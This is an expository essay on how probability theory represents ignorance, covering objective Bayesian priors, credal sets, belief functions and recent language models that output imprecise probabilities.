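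Jeffreys's prior also has a practical advantage. Kass and Wasserman report that, for one unknown, a range with 95% posterior probability contains the true value in close to 95% of repeated experiments. The discrepancy shrinks faster as data accumulate than with most other priors.

Choosing a prior is harder when there are several unknowns. Kass and Wasserman discuss an example that the statistician Bradley Efron used, in which someone measures 100 quantities once each, with a standard error of 1, and gives each a flat prior. Suppose all 100 are really zero and the person wants to estimate the sum of their squares. The measurement errors alone make the squared readings add up to about 100, and the posterior adds another 1 per quantity, so the estimate is about 200. The standard unbiased estimate instead subtracts 1 per quantity from the squared readings and is near 0. Priors that held almost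 no information about each quantity separately amounted to a strong belief about all of them together. A later section describes similar trouble with flat priors over many categories.

Clarke and Wasserman, in *Noninformative Priors and Nuisance Parameters*, study this conflict between being uninformative about one quantity and being uninformative about all of them. Bernardo and Berger deal with it by asking which quantity is of interest and constructing the prior for that quantity. *Reference Analysis* describes the method's purpose as finding, for each problem, a prior that lets the data dominate the answer. The method often works well as statistics, but it is harder to accept as an account of ignorance, because a person who knows nothing about 100 quantities is presumably in the same state of ignorance whichever one they are asked about.

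### Three priors for one coin

The rules disagree even about the untested coin. All the priors proposed for it belong to the Beta family, whose densities are proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$. The flat prior is Beta(1,1), Jeffreys's is Beta(1/2,1/2) and Haldane's is Beta(0,0). After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, the probability that the next toss lands heads is

$$\frac{h + a}{n + a + b}$$

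so the prior works like a record of $a$ imaginary heads and $b$ imaginary tails.

| Tosses so far | Flat | Jeffreys | Haldane |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | undefined |
| 1 head | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1 (as a limit) |
| 3 heads | 0.80 | 0.875 | 1 (as a limit) |
| 3 heads, 1 tail | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 30 heads, 10 tails | 0.738 | 0.744 | 0.75 |

Haldane's prior gives no prediction before the first toss because it is improper. Its curve rises so steeply near 0 and 1 that the area under it is infinite, so no rescaling can make it a probability distribution. Multiplying it by the probability of the data gives a proper posterior once the tosses include at least one head and one tail. If all the tosses have been heads, the posterior is also improper, and the prediction of 1 is the limit of the predictions from proper priors such as Beta(0.01, 0.01) as their two parameters shrink towards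 0.

The flat prior and Jeffreys's prior both give heads a probability of 1/2 on the first toss, but they differ greatly in how likely they make a strong bias. The flat prior puts 10% of its probability on biases within 0.05 of 0 or 1, and Jeffreys's puts about 29% there. Beta(0.01,0.01) puts about 97% there, which is close to certainty that the coin always lands the same way and would be a rash assumption about an ordinary coin.

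In other problems, a prior that puts heavy weight near 0 or 1 can be reasonable. Jaynes describes a chemist who finds an unlabelled jar and doesn't know whether the compound dissolves in water. One small sample dissolves, and the chemist concludes at once that the rest will too. Under the flat prior, the next sample has only a 2/3 probability of dissolving, and the probability that the next 98 all dissolve is 2%. Under Jeffreys's prior, the probability that all 98 dissolve is about 11%. Haldane's prior comes closest to the chemist's reasoning.

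Jaynes then points out that updating Haldane's prior on one head and one tail gives exactly the flat prior. He therefore reads the flat prior as the state of someone who knows that both results are physically possible, and Haldane's as the state of someone who doesn't know even that. Choosing between them requires information about the coin or the compound. That requirement is sensible, but someone who meets it is no longer completely ignorant, which weakens the case for treating any one of these priors as the state of knowing nothing.

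### The sampling plan

Jeffreys's prior depends on the plan for collecting data, because Fisher information is an average over data that might have occurred. Suppose a coin has landed heads 3 times in 12 tosses. If the plan was to toss it 12 times, the prior is Beta(1/2,1/2) and the probability of heads on the next toss is 3.5/13, or about 0.27. If the plan was to keep tossing until the third head, the prior is proportional to $\theta^{-1}(1-\theta)^{-1/2}$ and the probability is 3/12.5, or 0.24. The second prior gives more weight to small values of $\theta$ because the second plan produces more tosses, and therefore more information, when heads are rare. Reference priors also depend on the plan.

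Many Bayesians think this is a mistake, because the coin landed the same way in both cases and the experimenter's intentions didn't affect it. Defenders can answer that the choice of plan may reflect what the experimenter expects. Berger and colleagues reply more directly that they design a reference prior to be uninformative for a specified model, so that someone who uses it repeatedly with that model will get good results. On this view, there is no reason to expect one prior to suit both plans.

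That reply doesn't cover experiments that combine the two plans, which Kass and Wasserman discuss. Suppose one researcher tosses the coin 8 times and gets 2 heads, and another tosses it until a head appears, which takes 4 tosses. Analysing the first experiment with its own Jeffreys prior and then adding the second gives an estimate of 0.27 for the chance of heads. Starting with the second experiment and its prior gives 0.24, though the order in which someone reads the two reports shouldn't matter. The difference shrinks with more data, and with 30 heads in 120 tosses the two priors give 0.252 and 0.249.

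### Improper priors

Priors that don't add up to 1 can also lead to contradictions. Berger and colleagues discuss an example from Fraser, Monette and Ng. A machine holds a hidden positive whole number. With equal probability, it displays half the number (rounded down), double the number, or double the number plus one. If the display shows 10, the hidden number must be 20, 21 or 5. A flat prior over all the positive whole numbers makes these equally probable, so there is a 2/3 probability that the machine halved its number. The same calculation applies to practically any display, even though the machine halves its number only a third of the time, whatever the number is.

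A flat prior with an upper limit doesn't have this problem. If the hidden number can't exceed a million, any display above half a million must come from doubling. Such displays appear about half the time and bring the average probability of halving back to a third. Without the limit, there are no such displays to lower the average. A prior proportional to one over the number also avoids the problem, since it gives a probability of about 0.33 that a display of 10 came from halving.

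Berger and colleagues accept an improper prior only under two conditions. First, the posterior must be proper for every possible set of data. Second, averaged over the data likely to arise, the posterior must be close to the one from the same prior cut off at wide limits. Haldane's prior for a coin's bias fails the first condition, because the posterior is improper if every toss lands heads.

A common remedy for an improper prior is to replace it with a very wide proper one, but Kass and Wasserman warn that this often just hides the problem. After three heads, Beta(0.01,0.01) gives a 1 in 302 probability of tails on the next toss, while Beta(0.001,0.001) gives 1 in 3,002. Both look like reasonable substitutes for Haldane's prior, but if a tail would be very harmful, the decision depends almost entirely on which one the analyst happened to choose.

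### The conflict with Bayes' theorem

In 1979 the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued that objective rules of this kind conflict with Bayes' theorem, which their users rely on to learn from data. Kass and Wasserman give an example from his later work on maximum entropy. The only information about a die is that its expected score is 3.5, so the highest-entropy distribution gives each face a probability of 1/6. Someone then reports that the die landed on an odd number. Updating by Bayes' theorem gives 1, 3 and 5 a probability of 1/3 each. Treating the report as a second constraint and maximising entropy again gives them about 0.22, 0.32 and 0.47.

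In this case, the conflict is fairly easy to remove by dropping the expectation of 3.5 for this roll. That figure described what to expect before the report, and the average of 1, 3 and 5 is only 3, so there is no reason to keep the old expectation.

A more general result, from Abner Shimony and Kenneth Friedman, is harder to answer. Suppose the person had assigned some probability in advance to learning that the die's expected score was 3.5. Updating on this discovery can agree with maximum entropy only if the person was already certain of making it, which hardly anyone who claims to know nothing about a die would accept.

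Williamson (2009), in *Objective Bayesianism, Bayesian conditionalisation and voluntarism*, accepts that the two methods differ, but argues that the difference counts against updating by Bayes' theorem and that a person should follow maximum entropy instead. This position is consistent, but not every objective Bayesian can adopt it, because Jeffreys's priors and reference priors are designed for use in Bayes' theorem and would have no use without it.

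### From ignorance to convention

Subjectivists reject all such rules. They hold that a prior is one person's judgement, and that using a formula doesn't change this. Kadane (2006) objects that Jeffreys's priors, reference priors, invariance and maximum entropy contradict one another, as they do for the coin. He adds that analysts who must defend a personal prior have to study the subject in depth, which he thinks leads to better science.

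In 1968, Jaynes replied to subjective Bayesians that personal opinion belongs to psychology, and that two people with the same information shouldn't reach different conclusions. To the objection that complete ignorance doesn't exist, he answered that geometrical points don't exist either, and geometry still works. But different definitions of ignorance can lead to different priors, which weakens the comparison, since different constructions of a point lead to the same geometry.

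Jeffreys himself moved away from the idea of a uniquely correct prior, a change Kass and Wasserman trace through his books. In 1931 he wrote that a given set of data gives a proposition only one probability, and that anyone who assigns another is simply wrong. He later dropped the passage, and by 1955 he was suggesting that an international agreement could choose among methods that turned out equally good, as with units of measurement. He replied "but who needs a definition?" when the statistician Leonard Savage objected that nobody could define "know nothing" precisely.

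By 1996 most of the field had followed him. Kass and Wasserman found that researchers rarely still claimed that logic singled out one prior as uninformative. They instead compared priors by performance and treated them as defaults for when there was too little information to choose something better. *Reference Analysis* calls the search for one prior representing ignorance misguided, and offers reference priors as standards for scientists to agree on. In a published conversation with Irony and Singpurwalla, Bernardo says that people who use such priors are too often unaware of what the priors imply.

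The comparison with units is imperfect because a choice of prior, unlike a choice of units, can change the conclusion. After three heads in three tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.80 under the flat prior and 0.875 under Jeffreys's prior.

Some philosophers still look for the one distribution that evidence supports. *Invariant Equivocation* compares Williamson's rule with a variant from George Masterton, who averages all the distributions that the evidence allows. In the earlier example where the first of three outcomes has a chance between 0.3 and 0.9, Masterton's variant gives that outcome about 0.53 instead of Williamson's 1/3. His figure looks more natural, but it depends on his weights, which are flat over the possible chances. Weights flat on some other scale would give another number, as they did for the cube.

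Kass and Wasserman recommend Jeffreys's rule and its variants as "the default among the defaults" when data are plentiful, but they consider it dangerous to trust any default when data are few relative to the number of unknowns. Kass (2006) regards subjectivism as the right foundation and would like to retire the name "objective Bayesian". He is content to use default priors but would be reluctant to report a result unless the data outweighed every relevant prior. By that standard, 30 heads and 10 tails might be enough to report a probability for the next toss, but three heads, or no tosses at all, would not be.

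## Ignorance as a set of probabilities

Kass would be reluctant to report the 0.5 that a default prior gives for a coin nobody has tossed. Some philosophers and statisticians go further and think a person in this position shouldn't have a single probability. Elga (2010) argues against them in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, but gives a good example of what they have in mind. A stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then another tube. How probable is it that the next object will be toothpaste? There are no relevant statistics or obvious symmetries, and 54% seems no better supported than 18% or 91%.

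The philosopher Isaac Levi held that evidence can be so thin that any definite probability would be "unwarranted and arbitrary". Even a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power would have the same reason not to give one. The statistician Peter Walley likewise thought beliefs should be indeterminate when evidence is scarce. Mahtani lists versions of the idea from Keynes in 1921 to Richard Bradley in 2009.

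The philosopher James Joyce adds that adopting a single distribution commits someone to many other probabilities. Someone who spreads probability evenly over the untested coin's possible biases must also assign a probability of 21/101, about 0.21, to getting 40 to 60 heads in the first 100 tosses. It is hard to see what evidence about an untested coin could support that figure.

### Lower and upper probability

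In place of a single distribution, Levi, Walley and Joyce represent a state of belief with a credal set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to a committee. Each member has a complete distribution, and the person believes whatever all the members agree on. The lower and upper probabilities of an outcome $X$ are the smallest and largest values that any member $p$ of the set $\mathcal{P}$ gives it:

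$$\underline{P}(X) = \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} p(X), \qquad \overline{P}(X) = \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} p(X) = 1 - \underline{P}(\text{not } X)$$

The lower and upper probabilities of heads are both 0.5 for the fair coin. For the untested coin, the usual choice is the vacuous set, which makes the lower probability 0 and the upper probability 1.

The philosopher Franz Huber suggests measuring the lack of evidence about a claim by adding the lower probabilities of the claim and its negation, then subtracting the total from 1. The result is 0 for the fair coin and 1 for the untested one. It is 0 for every claim when belief is a single distribution, so anyone who always uses one in effect assumes that evidence is never lacking. But a wide range of probabilities doesn't always mean little evidence. If one reliable witness says a coin favours heads and another equally reliable one says it favours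 tails, the range may be wide because the evidence conflicts.

A credal set can also come from precise information. Suppose good records show that one machine part has a 0.7 chance of lasting the year and another has a 0.6 chance, but nobody has recorded whether such parts tend to fail together. The chance that both last the year could be anything from 0.3 to 0.6. Multiplying the two numbers gives 0.42, which is correct only if the failures are independent.

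Averaging the members into one distribution can destroy something they all agree on. Suppose two experts both think that events $X$ and $Y$ are independent. One gives each event a probability of 1/3, and the other gives each 2/3. On average, $X$ and $Y$ each have a probability of 1/2, and they occur together with probability 5/18. Independence would require 1/4, so the average makes $X$ and $Y$ dependent, although both experts think they are independent.

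New evidence updates each member of the set by Bayes' theorem and removes any member that assigned the evidence a probability of 0. The vacuous set usually stays vacuous under this rule, however much evidence comes in. A later section discusses this problem.

Credal sets also let a person refuse a bet at any odds. With a single distribution, if one side of a bet has an expected value of −$2, the other side has an expected value of $2, so at least one side is acceptable. With a set, one side may have a negative expected value under some distributions, while the other side has a negative expected value under others. A person can then turn down both sides, which many people would consider part of suspending judgement.

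### Ellsberg's urn

A problem that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961 gives some evidence that people treat unknown chances differently from known ones. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 others that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one marble, and each bet below pays the same prize.

| Bet | Wins if the marble is | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1/3 |
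| II | blue | 0 to 2/3 |
| III | red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer bet I to bet II and bet IV to bet III. No single distribution can explain both choices. Let $r$, $b$ and $y$ be the probabilities of the three colours. Someone who prefers I to II because it is more likely to win must believe that $r > b$. Preferring IV to III for the same reason requires $b + y > r + y$, and so $b > r$.

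A credal set explains the choices if people also judge each bet by its worst case, since 1/3 is better than 0 and 2/3 is better than 1/3. The set alone doesn't explain them, because someone with the same set who judged each bet by the middle of its range would have no preference in either pair.

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest another explanation, that people are applying a habit from ordinary life, where anyone who offers a bet probably has some advantage. A person who suspects that the urn's owner will stack it against them can make Ellsberg's choices even with precise probabilities. Some experiments have also found the pattern to be less common than researchers usually assume. Suspicion may well explain much of what people do, but the same choices might still be reasonable with an urn known not to be rigged.

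The urn also shows why a list of ranges is a poor substitute for the set itself. Blue and yellow both range from 0 to 2/3, but their probabilities add up to exactly 2/3 in every member. Now suppose someone looks at the marble and reports that it isn't yellow. Each member's probability of red becomes

$$\frac{1/3}{1/3 + b}$$

which is 1 if there are no blue marbles and 1/3 if there are 60. Red had an exact probability before the report and has a range afterwards. That seems right, because the report makes the unknown number of blue marbles relevant to red.

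### Indifference and indecision

Defenders of a single distribution say that a probability of 0.5 already expresses suspended judgement about the untested coin. The philosopher Mark Kaplan replies that this confuses indecision with indifference, because an indifferent person has concluded that two options are equally good, while an undecided person has reached no conclusion.

A small improvement to one option can distinguish indifference from indecision. Suppose someone has no preference between $50 in cash and a ticket that pays $100 if the untested coin lands heads. If they are indifferent, they should prefer $51 to the ticket. If they are undecided, they may still have no preference. With the vacuous set, the ticket's expected value ranges from $0 to $100, and both cash offers fall inside that range.

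This answers the objection that indecision makes no difference to behaviour, but it also means that an undecided person can lose money through swaps that each seem permissible. They may swap $51 for the ticket and then swap the ticket for $50, losing a dollar.

### White's coin game

In 2010 the philosopher Roger White published a puzzle that seems to force a probability of 0.5 on a claim a person knows nothing about. Topey describes it in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* with two players, Jack and Mark. Mark knows nothing about some claim $p$, so on the imprecise view he gives it the whole range from 0 to 1. He knows a certain coin is fair, so he gives heads 0.5. Jack knows whether $p$ is true. He paints over the coin, then writes whichever of "p" and "not p" is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side. He tosses the coin, and Mark sees it land with "p"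 facing up.

The true statement is on the heads side, so Mark now knows that $p$ is true if the coin landed heads and false if it landed tails. He must therefore have the same attitude to $p$ and to heads. Before the toss, his probability for $p$ was a range from 0 to 1 and his probability for heads was exactly 0.5, so at least one of them has to change.

White thinks neither attitude should change. Mark can't see which side is heads, and he has learned nothing that seems to bear on $p$ alone. But both can stay the same only if $p$ had a probability of 0.5 from the start.

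Suppose Mark tries to avoid this by changing his probability for $p$ to 0.5 after the toss. He would have done the same if "not p" had come up, so he knows in advance that he will end up at 0.5. Under the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, a person who knows what probability they will rationally hold later must hold it now. Mark must therefore again give $p$ a probability of 0.5 before the toss.

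Updating the credal set member by member produces a different result. Take a member that gives $p$ a probability of $x$. There are two ways for "p" to land face up. Either $p$ is true and the coin landed heads, which has probability $x/2$, or $p$ is false and the coin landed tails, which has probability $(1-x)/2$. The member's new probability of heads is therefore

$$\frac{x/2}{x/2 + (1-x)/2} = x$$

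For a member of the set that gives $p$ a probability of 0.9, seeing "p" face up is good evidence that the coin landed heads, so the probability of heads rises to 0.9. For a member that gives $p$ only 0.1, it falls to 0.1. The set includes members with every probability for $p$ from 0 to 1, so the probability of heads spreads from exactly 0.5 to that whole range, while the range for $p$ stays the same. This widening is called dilation.

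Dilation is uncomfortable because it happens whichever side comes up. If Mark sees "not p", the member at $x$ now gives heads probability $1 - x$, so the set again ranges from 0 to 1. White argues that by Reflection, Mark should therefore give heads the whole range before the toss, even though he knows the coin is fair.

Dilation can also give people a reason to avoid information. If Mark judges bets by their worst case, a ticket paying $100 on heads is worth $50 to him before he looks at the coin and nothing afterwards, whatever he sees, so he would pay not to look. In contrast, the statistician I. J. Good showed that people with a single probability distribution should never expect free information to make their decisions worse.

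Joyce accepts that the probability of heads dilates but denies that Mark ends up in the same state either way. A member of the set that gives heads probability $x$ after seeing "p" would give it $1-x$ after seeing "not p", for example 0.9 and 0.1. Each member considers "p" and "not p" equally likely to appear, so its expected future probability of heads is $x/2 + (1-x)/2$, or 0.5. Every member therefore satisfies Reflection. The set seems to violate Reflection if we look only at its range, which is the same in both cases.

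Topey replies that the committee members are only mathematical functions, and that which function assigns which number makes no psychological difference. The real difference between the two outcomes is that Mark is certain in one that $p$ goes with heads, and in the other that it goes with tails. Topey argues that such differences don't normally suspend Reflection.

In Topey's example, Mark can't remember who came to his party. He gives Amanda a probability of 0.3, and Becky and Carl 0.7 each. Jill promises to tell him tomorrow either that Amanda and Becky were both there or both absent, or that Amanda and Carl were both there or both absent. Topey calculates that either message would change Amanda's probability to 0.5, so Mark should move to 0.5 today. The two messages would still leave him with different beliefs about who came together.

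The figure of 0.5 is debatable. If the guests decided independently and Jill picks a statement at random when both are true, her promise already changes Amanda's probability to about 0.43, and neither message changes it further. The argument still holds, because it depends only on the probability being the same after either message.

Topey also derives a consequence that Joyce may not want. Suppose Mark's attitude to heads differs between the two outcomes. After seeing "p", he must have the same attitude to heads as to $p$, and after seeing "not p", the same attitude to heads as to not-$p$. His attitudes to $p$ and not-$p$ don't change during the game, so they must have differed from the start, even though he knew nothing about either.

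A defender of credal sets could probably accept that the attitudes to $p$ and not-$p$ always differ, even when their ranges match, in the sense that any member of the set that gives $p$ a high probability gives not-$p$ a low one. But accepting this makes it harder to say that equal ignorance about two claims calls for the same attitude to each.

### Elga's two bets

Elga asks how someone with a credal set should choose between actions. Take a claim $H$, such as that it will rain tomorrow, and suppose the evidence gives it a range from 0.1 to 0.8. Someone offers two bets in quick succession, having explained in advance that both are coming:

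| | $H$ true | $H$ false | Expected value across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 | −$5 to $12.50 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 | −$7.50 to $10 |
| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 | $5 |

Bet A has a positive expected value under some members of the set and a negative one under others, so either taking or refusing it seems permissible. The same goes for bet B. But then a person may refuse both and get nothing, when taking both would have won $5 for certain. Someone with a single distribution would never refuse both, because refusing A makes sense only if $H$ has a probability of at least 0.6, and refusing B only if it is at most 0.4. The problem is just as bad for the vacuous set, under which each bet's expected value ranges from −$10 to $15.

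Elga considers requiring people to bet as if $H$ had the probability in the middle of its range, here 0.45. This removes the problem, but a ticket that pays $100 if it rains would then be worth exactly $45. It is odd for evidence to support a price of exactly $45 when it is too vague to support a probability of exactly 0.45.

Levi accepted that refusing both bets can be rational, because he thought a person need not follow the same member of the set in two separate decisions. Other philosophers pointed out a type of decision rule for credal sets that forbids refusing both, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele object that the rule gives strange advice in other problems, and they see nothing wrong with letting people refuse both bets.

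A person who knows both bets are coming might reasonably plan for them together, since taking both is better than taking neither under every probability in the credal set. Once they have refused bet A, the plan requires them to accept B, even though nothing about the rain has changed and B would have been optional if nobody had offered A. Sticking to the plan may be sensible, but it adds something to the credal set that the evidence about rain doesn't provide.

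The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if Elga's argument worked, it would also rule out the possibility of goods that a person can't rank against each other, such as two very different careers. It also separates belief from action, so a lack of good decision rules wouldn't show that credal sets misdescribe belief. This second defence is less helpful to someone building a system that has to act than to a philosopher, because the system still needs a decision rule.

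### Carr's alternative

Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, argues that the charge of arbitrariness against single probabilities also applies to ranges. If the jellyfish evidence can't support a probability of exactly 0.44, it is hard to see how it can support a range of exactly 0.2 to 0.8, since a range from 0.2 to 0.80001 would fit just as well. A defender of ranges could answer that both ranges are permissible, but a defender of single probabilities can say the same about 0.44 and 0.45. The vacuous set avoids choosing limits but leads to the learning problem.

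Carr proposes that a person should have a precise probability while being uncertain whether it is the right one to have. For example, they might give toothpaste a probability of 0.5 and also think that the evidence could really support 0.2 or 0.8. This resembles a second-order distribution, except that the person is uncertain which probability the evidence supports, rather than what the actual chance is, as with the untested coin landing heads. The person's doubts can fade gradually, so the range doesn't need a sharp limit at 0.8.

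This is a good answer to the claim that a precise probability always expresses a definite view, but it leaves open where the 0.5 comes from. Averaging the candidates requires weights, and making them equal by default brings back the usual problems with the principle of indifference.

Precise probabilities also leave Ellsberg's choices unexplained if people simply maximise expected value, but Carr points out that this is a further assumption about how they act. Someone who is unsure what to believe might reasonably be cautious about bets that depend on the answer. Carr's view and the imprecise one could then recommend the same behaviour, and much of the remaining disagreement would be about whether to represent the doubt in the probability itself or separately.

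### Belief functions

Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed a related way to represent ignorance, called a belief function. An ordinary distribution divides probability among single outcomes. A belief function divides a total of 1, called mass, among sets of outcomes, and mass on a set doesn't specify how its members should share it. The belief in a set $A$ is all the mass on $A$ and on the sets inside it:

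$$\text{Bel}(A) = \sum_{B \subseteq A} m(B)$$

In this format, Ellsberg's urn has a mass of 1/3 on red and 2/3 on the pair "blue or yellow", so the belief in blue alone is 0 and the belief in "blue or yellow" is 2/3. Putting all the mass on the full set of outcomes represents complete ignorance.

Every belief function corresponds to a credal set, the set of distributions that give each set of outcomes at least as much probability as the belief function does. For the urn, this is the same credal set as before. But some credal sets don't correspond to any belief function. If someone knows only that none of three outcomes has a probability above 0.6, each pair of outcomes has a lower probability of 0.4 and each single outcome has a lower probability of 0. A belief function would have to put a mass of 0.4 on each of the three pairs, for a total of 1.2, but masses must sum to 1.

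To make a decision, users of belief functions often convert them into a single distribution by dividing each set's mass equally among its members, which gives each colour in the urn a probability of 1/3. This brings back the principle of indifference, but only for the decision. The belief function still records which part of the result came from an even split made for lack of information.

### Language models with sets as outputs

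*Random-Set Large Language Models* (Mubashar, Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2025) presents language models that output belief functions, and uses the sentence "Joe likes to play ___" to explain why. An ordinary model may give "baseball" and "basketball" a probability of 0.5 each either because both are right or because it lacks the information to tell which is. A belief function can put a mass of 0.5 on each word in the first case and a mass of 1 on the set containing both in the second.

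A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has too many possible sets of tokens to score them all. The researchers therefore grouped similar tokens into 8,000 clusters and replaced the model's last layer with one that scores 40,000 sets: the single tokens and the clusters. In training, the target for a set is 1 if it contains the true next token and 0 if it doesn't, and penalties discourage negative masses and a total above 1. To choose the next token, the model splits each cluster's mass equally among the tokens in it. The gap between the chosen token's lower and upper probabilities serves as a measure of ignorance.

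Mubashar and colleagues trained small open models from 2023 both ways and tested them on 500 multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy rose from 83.2% to 89.6% for Llama 2, from 91.6% to 93.0% for Mistral, and from 87.6% to 91.8% for Phi-2. They then gave Llama 2 the wrong context to see whether its uncertainty would rise. The average gap grew from 0.13 to 0.28 on questions about a passage, but only from 0.00 to 0.02 on the multiple-choice questions. The ordinary model's entropy also rose in both tests, so it isn't clear that the gap provided any information that entropy didn't.

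The training target also does little to reward expressing ignorance. The average penalty for a set is lowest when its score equals the probability that it contains the next token. If "baseball" and "basketball" each come next half the time, the best scores are 0.5 for each word and 1 for the pair. The two words' scores already add up to 1, so no mass is left for the pair itself. A model that fitted its training data perfectly would therefore output an ordinary probability distribution, and any mass on clusters may partly reflect imperfect fitting. The difficulty is general, since *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) relies on a theorem that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for imprecise probabilities. The same obstacle matters when judging whether a system's uncertainty is honest.

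### Credal sets from several networks

Other researchers build the credal set from several networks. *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (Caprio, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) presents an early method that starts with a few priors over a network's weights and a few assumptions about how the data arise. It trains on each combination, and the credal set contains the results and every weighted mixture of them. The paper argues against using any single prior, even a so-called uninformative one, to represent ignorance. The method performed better than a standard ensemble of Bayesian networks at predicting vehicle motion and at modelling blood glucose for an artificial pancreas. Someone still has to choose the initial priors, so Carr's question about where the limits come from applies here too.

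Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, build the set from the network that gives the training data the highest probability and others that give it at least a fraction $\alpha$ of that probability. For a coin that lands heads 6 times in 10 tosses, the best estimate of its chance of heads is 0.6. A chance of 0.5 makes the data about 0.82 times as probable as 0.6 does, so the set includes a fair coin if $\alpha$ is 0.8 but excludes it if $\alpha$ is 0.9.

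Löhr and colleagues also changed how training begins. Newly initialised networks usually give nearly uniform outputs, so a set of them agrees closely before any learning has happened. If those outputs are treated as a credal set, their agreement implies that the classes are known to be equally likely. The researchers instead started each network with almost all its probability on a different class, by adding a large constant to that class's score. The initial set then covers every possible distribution and shrinks as the networks learn. With one network per class, the average output is uniform under either method, so the difference is visible only in the set.

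They tested the method on data where many people had labelled each item, and treated the spread of labels as the correct distribution. Lowering $\alpha$ made the sets include the correct distribution more often but also made them wider. On a set of language questions, the method achieved high coverage levels that a rival method with its own adjustable threshold couldn't reach.

Wide sets made the model worse at spotting unfamiliar images. After training on ten kinds of everyday object, the model was tested on how often an image from a different collection produced a more uncertain output than a familiar one. With photographs of house numbers, this happened 95% of the time when $\alpha$ was 1, but only 58% when $\alpha$ was 0.2 and the sets were wider, which is barely better than chance. A model that is highly uncertain about every image can't use its uncertainty to tell unfamiliar images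 from familiar ones.

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, use a credal set to decide whether a language model should answer. They add five separately trained sets of small weight adjustments, called adapters, to one pretrained model. Each adapter gives every candidate answer a probability, and the lowest and highest of the five are that answer's lower and upper probabilities. The system commits to an answer only if its lower probability is above the upper probability of every alternative. Otherwise it returns every answer the rule hasn't eliminated.

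If the adapters give "Paris" probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9 and "Lyon" probabilities between 0.1 and 0.3, the system answers "Paris". If the ranges were 0.4 to 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5, it would return both.

For longer answers, the system groups wordings that all five adapters classify as having the same meaning. It can't generate every possible answer, so it adds the probability of the rest to every upper probability, which makes its estimates more cautious.

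The three small open models tested, all from 2024, committed to an answer on 73% to 91% of multiple-choice questions and were right on 89% to 98% of those. On a reading test, they committed on 31% to 48% of questions when given the correct passage and on 4% to 8% when given the wrong one.

The fairest comparison is with the same five adapters averaged into one distribution, since this separates the benefit of the credal set from that of having five adapters. The credal set was only slightly better for ranking answers by reliability. When Gemma 2 answered the 80% of reading questions it was most confident about, its accuracy was 85.0% with the credal set and 84.5% with the average.

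The difference was larger for detecting a wrong passage. On a set of trivia questions, Gemma's credal score ranked a question with the wrong passage as more uncertain than one with the right passage 88% of the time, against 72% for the best score from the averaged adapters. With Qwen 2.5, though, the averaged adapters did better at this task. The credal rule needs no tuned threshold, but running five adapters takes five times as much compute as running one.

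A narrow range shows only that the adapters agree. When Manchingal and colleagues gave Gemma harmful requests, it committed to an answer 97% of the time, compared with 38% for harmless ones, because safety training had made all five adapters refuse. The adapters also share one pretrained model, and if they inherit the same mistake from it, the system commits confidently to a wrong answer.

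## Whether ignorance can survive a change in how outcomes are described

Every approach described so far starts from a list of outcomes or a scale for an unknown quantity. But the same possibilities can usually be listed in several ways, and choosing one list over another gives no evidence about which outcome is true. In an example Keynes gave in 1921, a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and we have no idea which. The principle of indifference gives each country a probability of 1/3. But Ireland and Great Britain together make up the British Isles, so we could equally ask whether he comes from France or the British Isles, and then France gets 1/2.

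Philosophers call this kind of change a coarsening if it merges outcomes and a refinement if it splits them. The objective Bayesian rules also give answers that depend on the list. Maximum entropy gives France 1/3 on the longer list and 1/2 on the shorter one. Jeffreys's prior gives consistent answers when the scale changes, but merging two countries isn't a change of scale. If many visitors come from these countries in unknown proportions, Jeffreys's prior over the proportions gives the next visitor a 1/3 probability of being French with three categories and 1/2 with two.

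The vacuous set passes the test because it gives France the range from 0 to 1 on either list. Smaller credal sets fail if they have to treat every list alike. If each item on any list had a range of 0.2 to 0.8, the probabilities for six countries would add up to at least 1.2, when they must add up to 1. Eva's *Principles of Indifference* cites work by the philosopher Susanna Rinard showing that narrower ranges lead to incoherent probabilities.

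### Looking for the right list

We could avoid the problem by applying the principle to only one of the lists. Kass and Wasserman suggest using scientific judgement to choose a suitable level of detail. This is sensible advice for a statistician, but someone who knows enough to choose a list is no longer completely ignorant.

Another suggestion is to always use the most detailed list of outcomes. The course text *HPS 0628 Paradox* considers two coins in a frame. The most detailed list has four arrangements of heads and tails, which gives one head and one tail a probability of 1/2. That would be right for tossed coins. But if the frame belongs to a collector, the coins probably show one of each so that visitors can see both sides, so 1/2 is too low. A more serious problem is that there may be no most detailed list. We can divide France into regions, then towns, then streets, and a range of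 lengths as finely as we like.

### White's reply

In the 2010 paper that contains his coin game, Roger White argues that the paradox rests on a mistake about the evidence and that the principle is sound. His example is a factory that makes squares of unknown size, but the same reasoning applies to Keynes's countries. White calls two claims evidentially symmetric when we have no more reason to believe either one than the other. He assumes that this relation is transitive, so if A is symmetric with B, and B with C, then A is symmetric with C. He also assumes that we have more reason to believe a claim than a more specific one that implies it, unless we have ruled out the cases that only the broader claim covers.

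Suppose that Ireland is symmetric with France, and France with the British Isles. By transitivity, Ireland is symmetric with the British Isles. But the British Isles include Great Britain as well as Ireland, so we have more reason to believe that the man comes from the British Isles than from Ireland. The two symmetries therefore can't both hold, and the principle never requires us to give France a probability of both 1/3 and 1/2.

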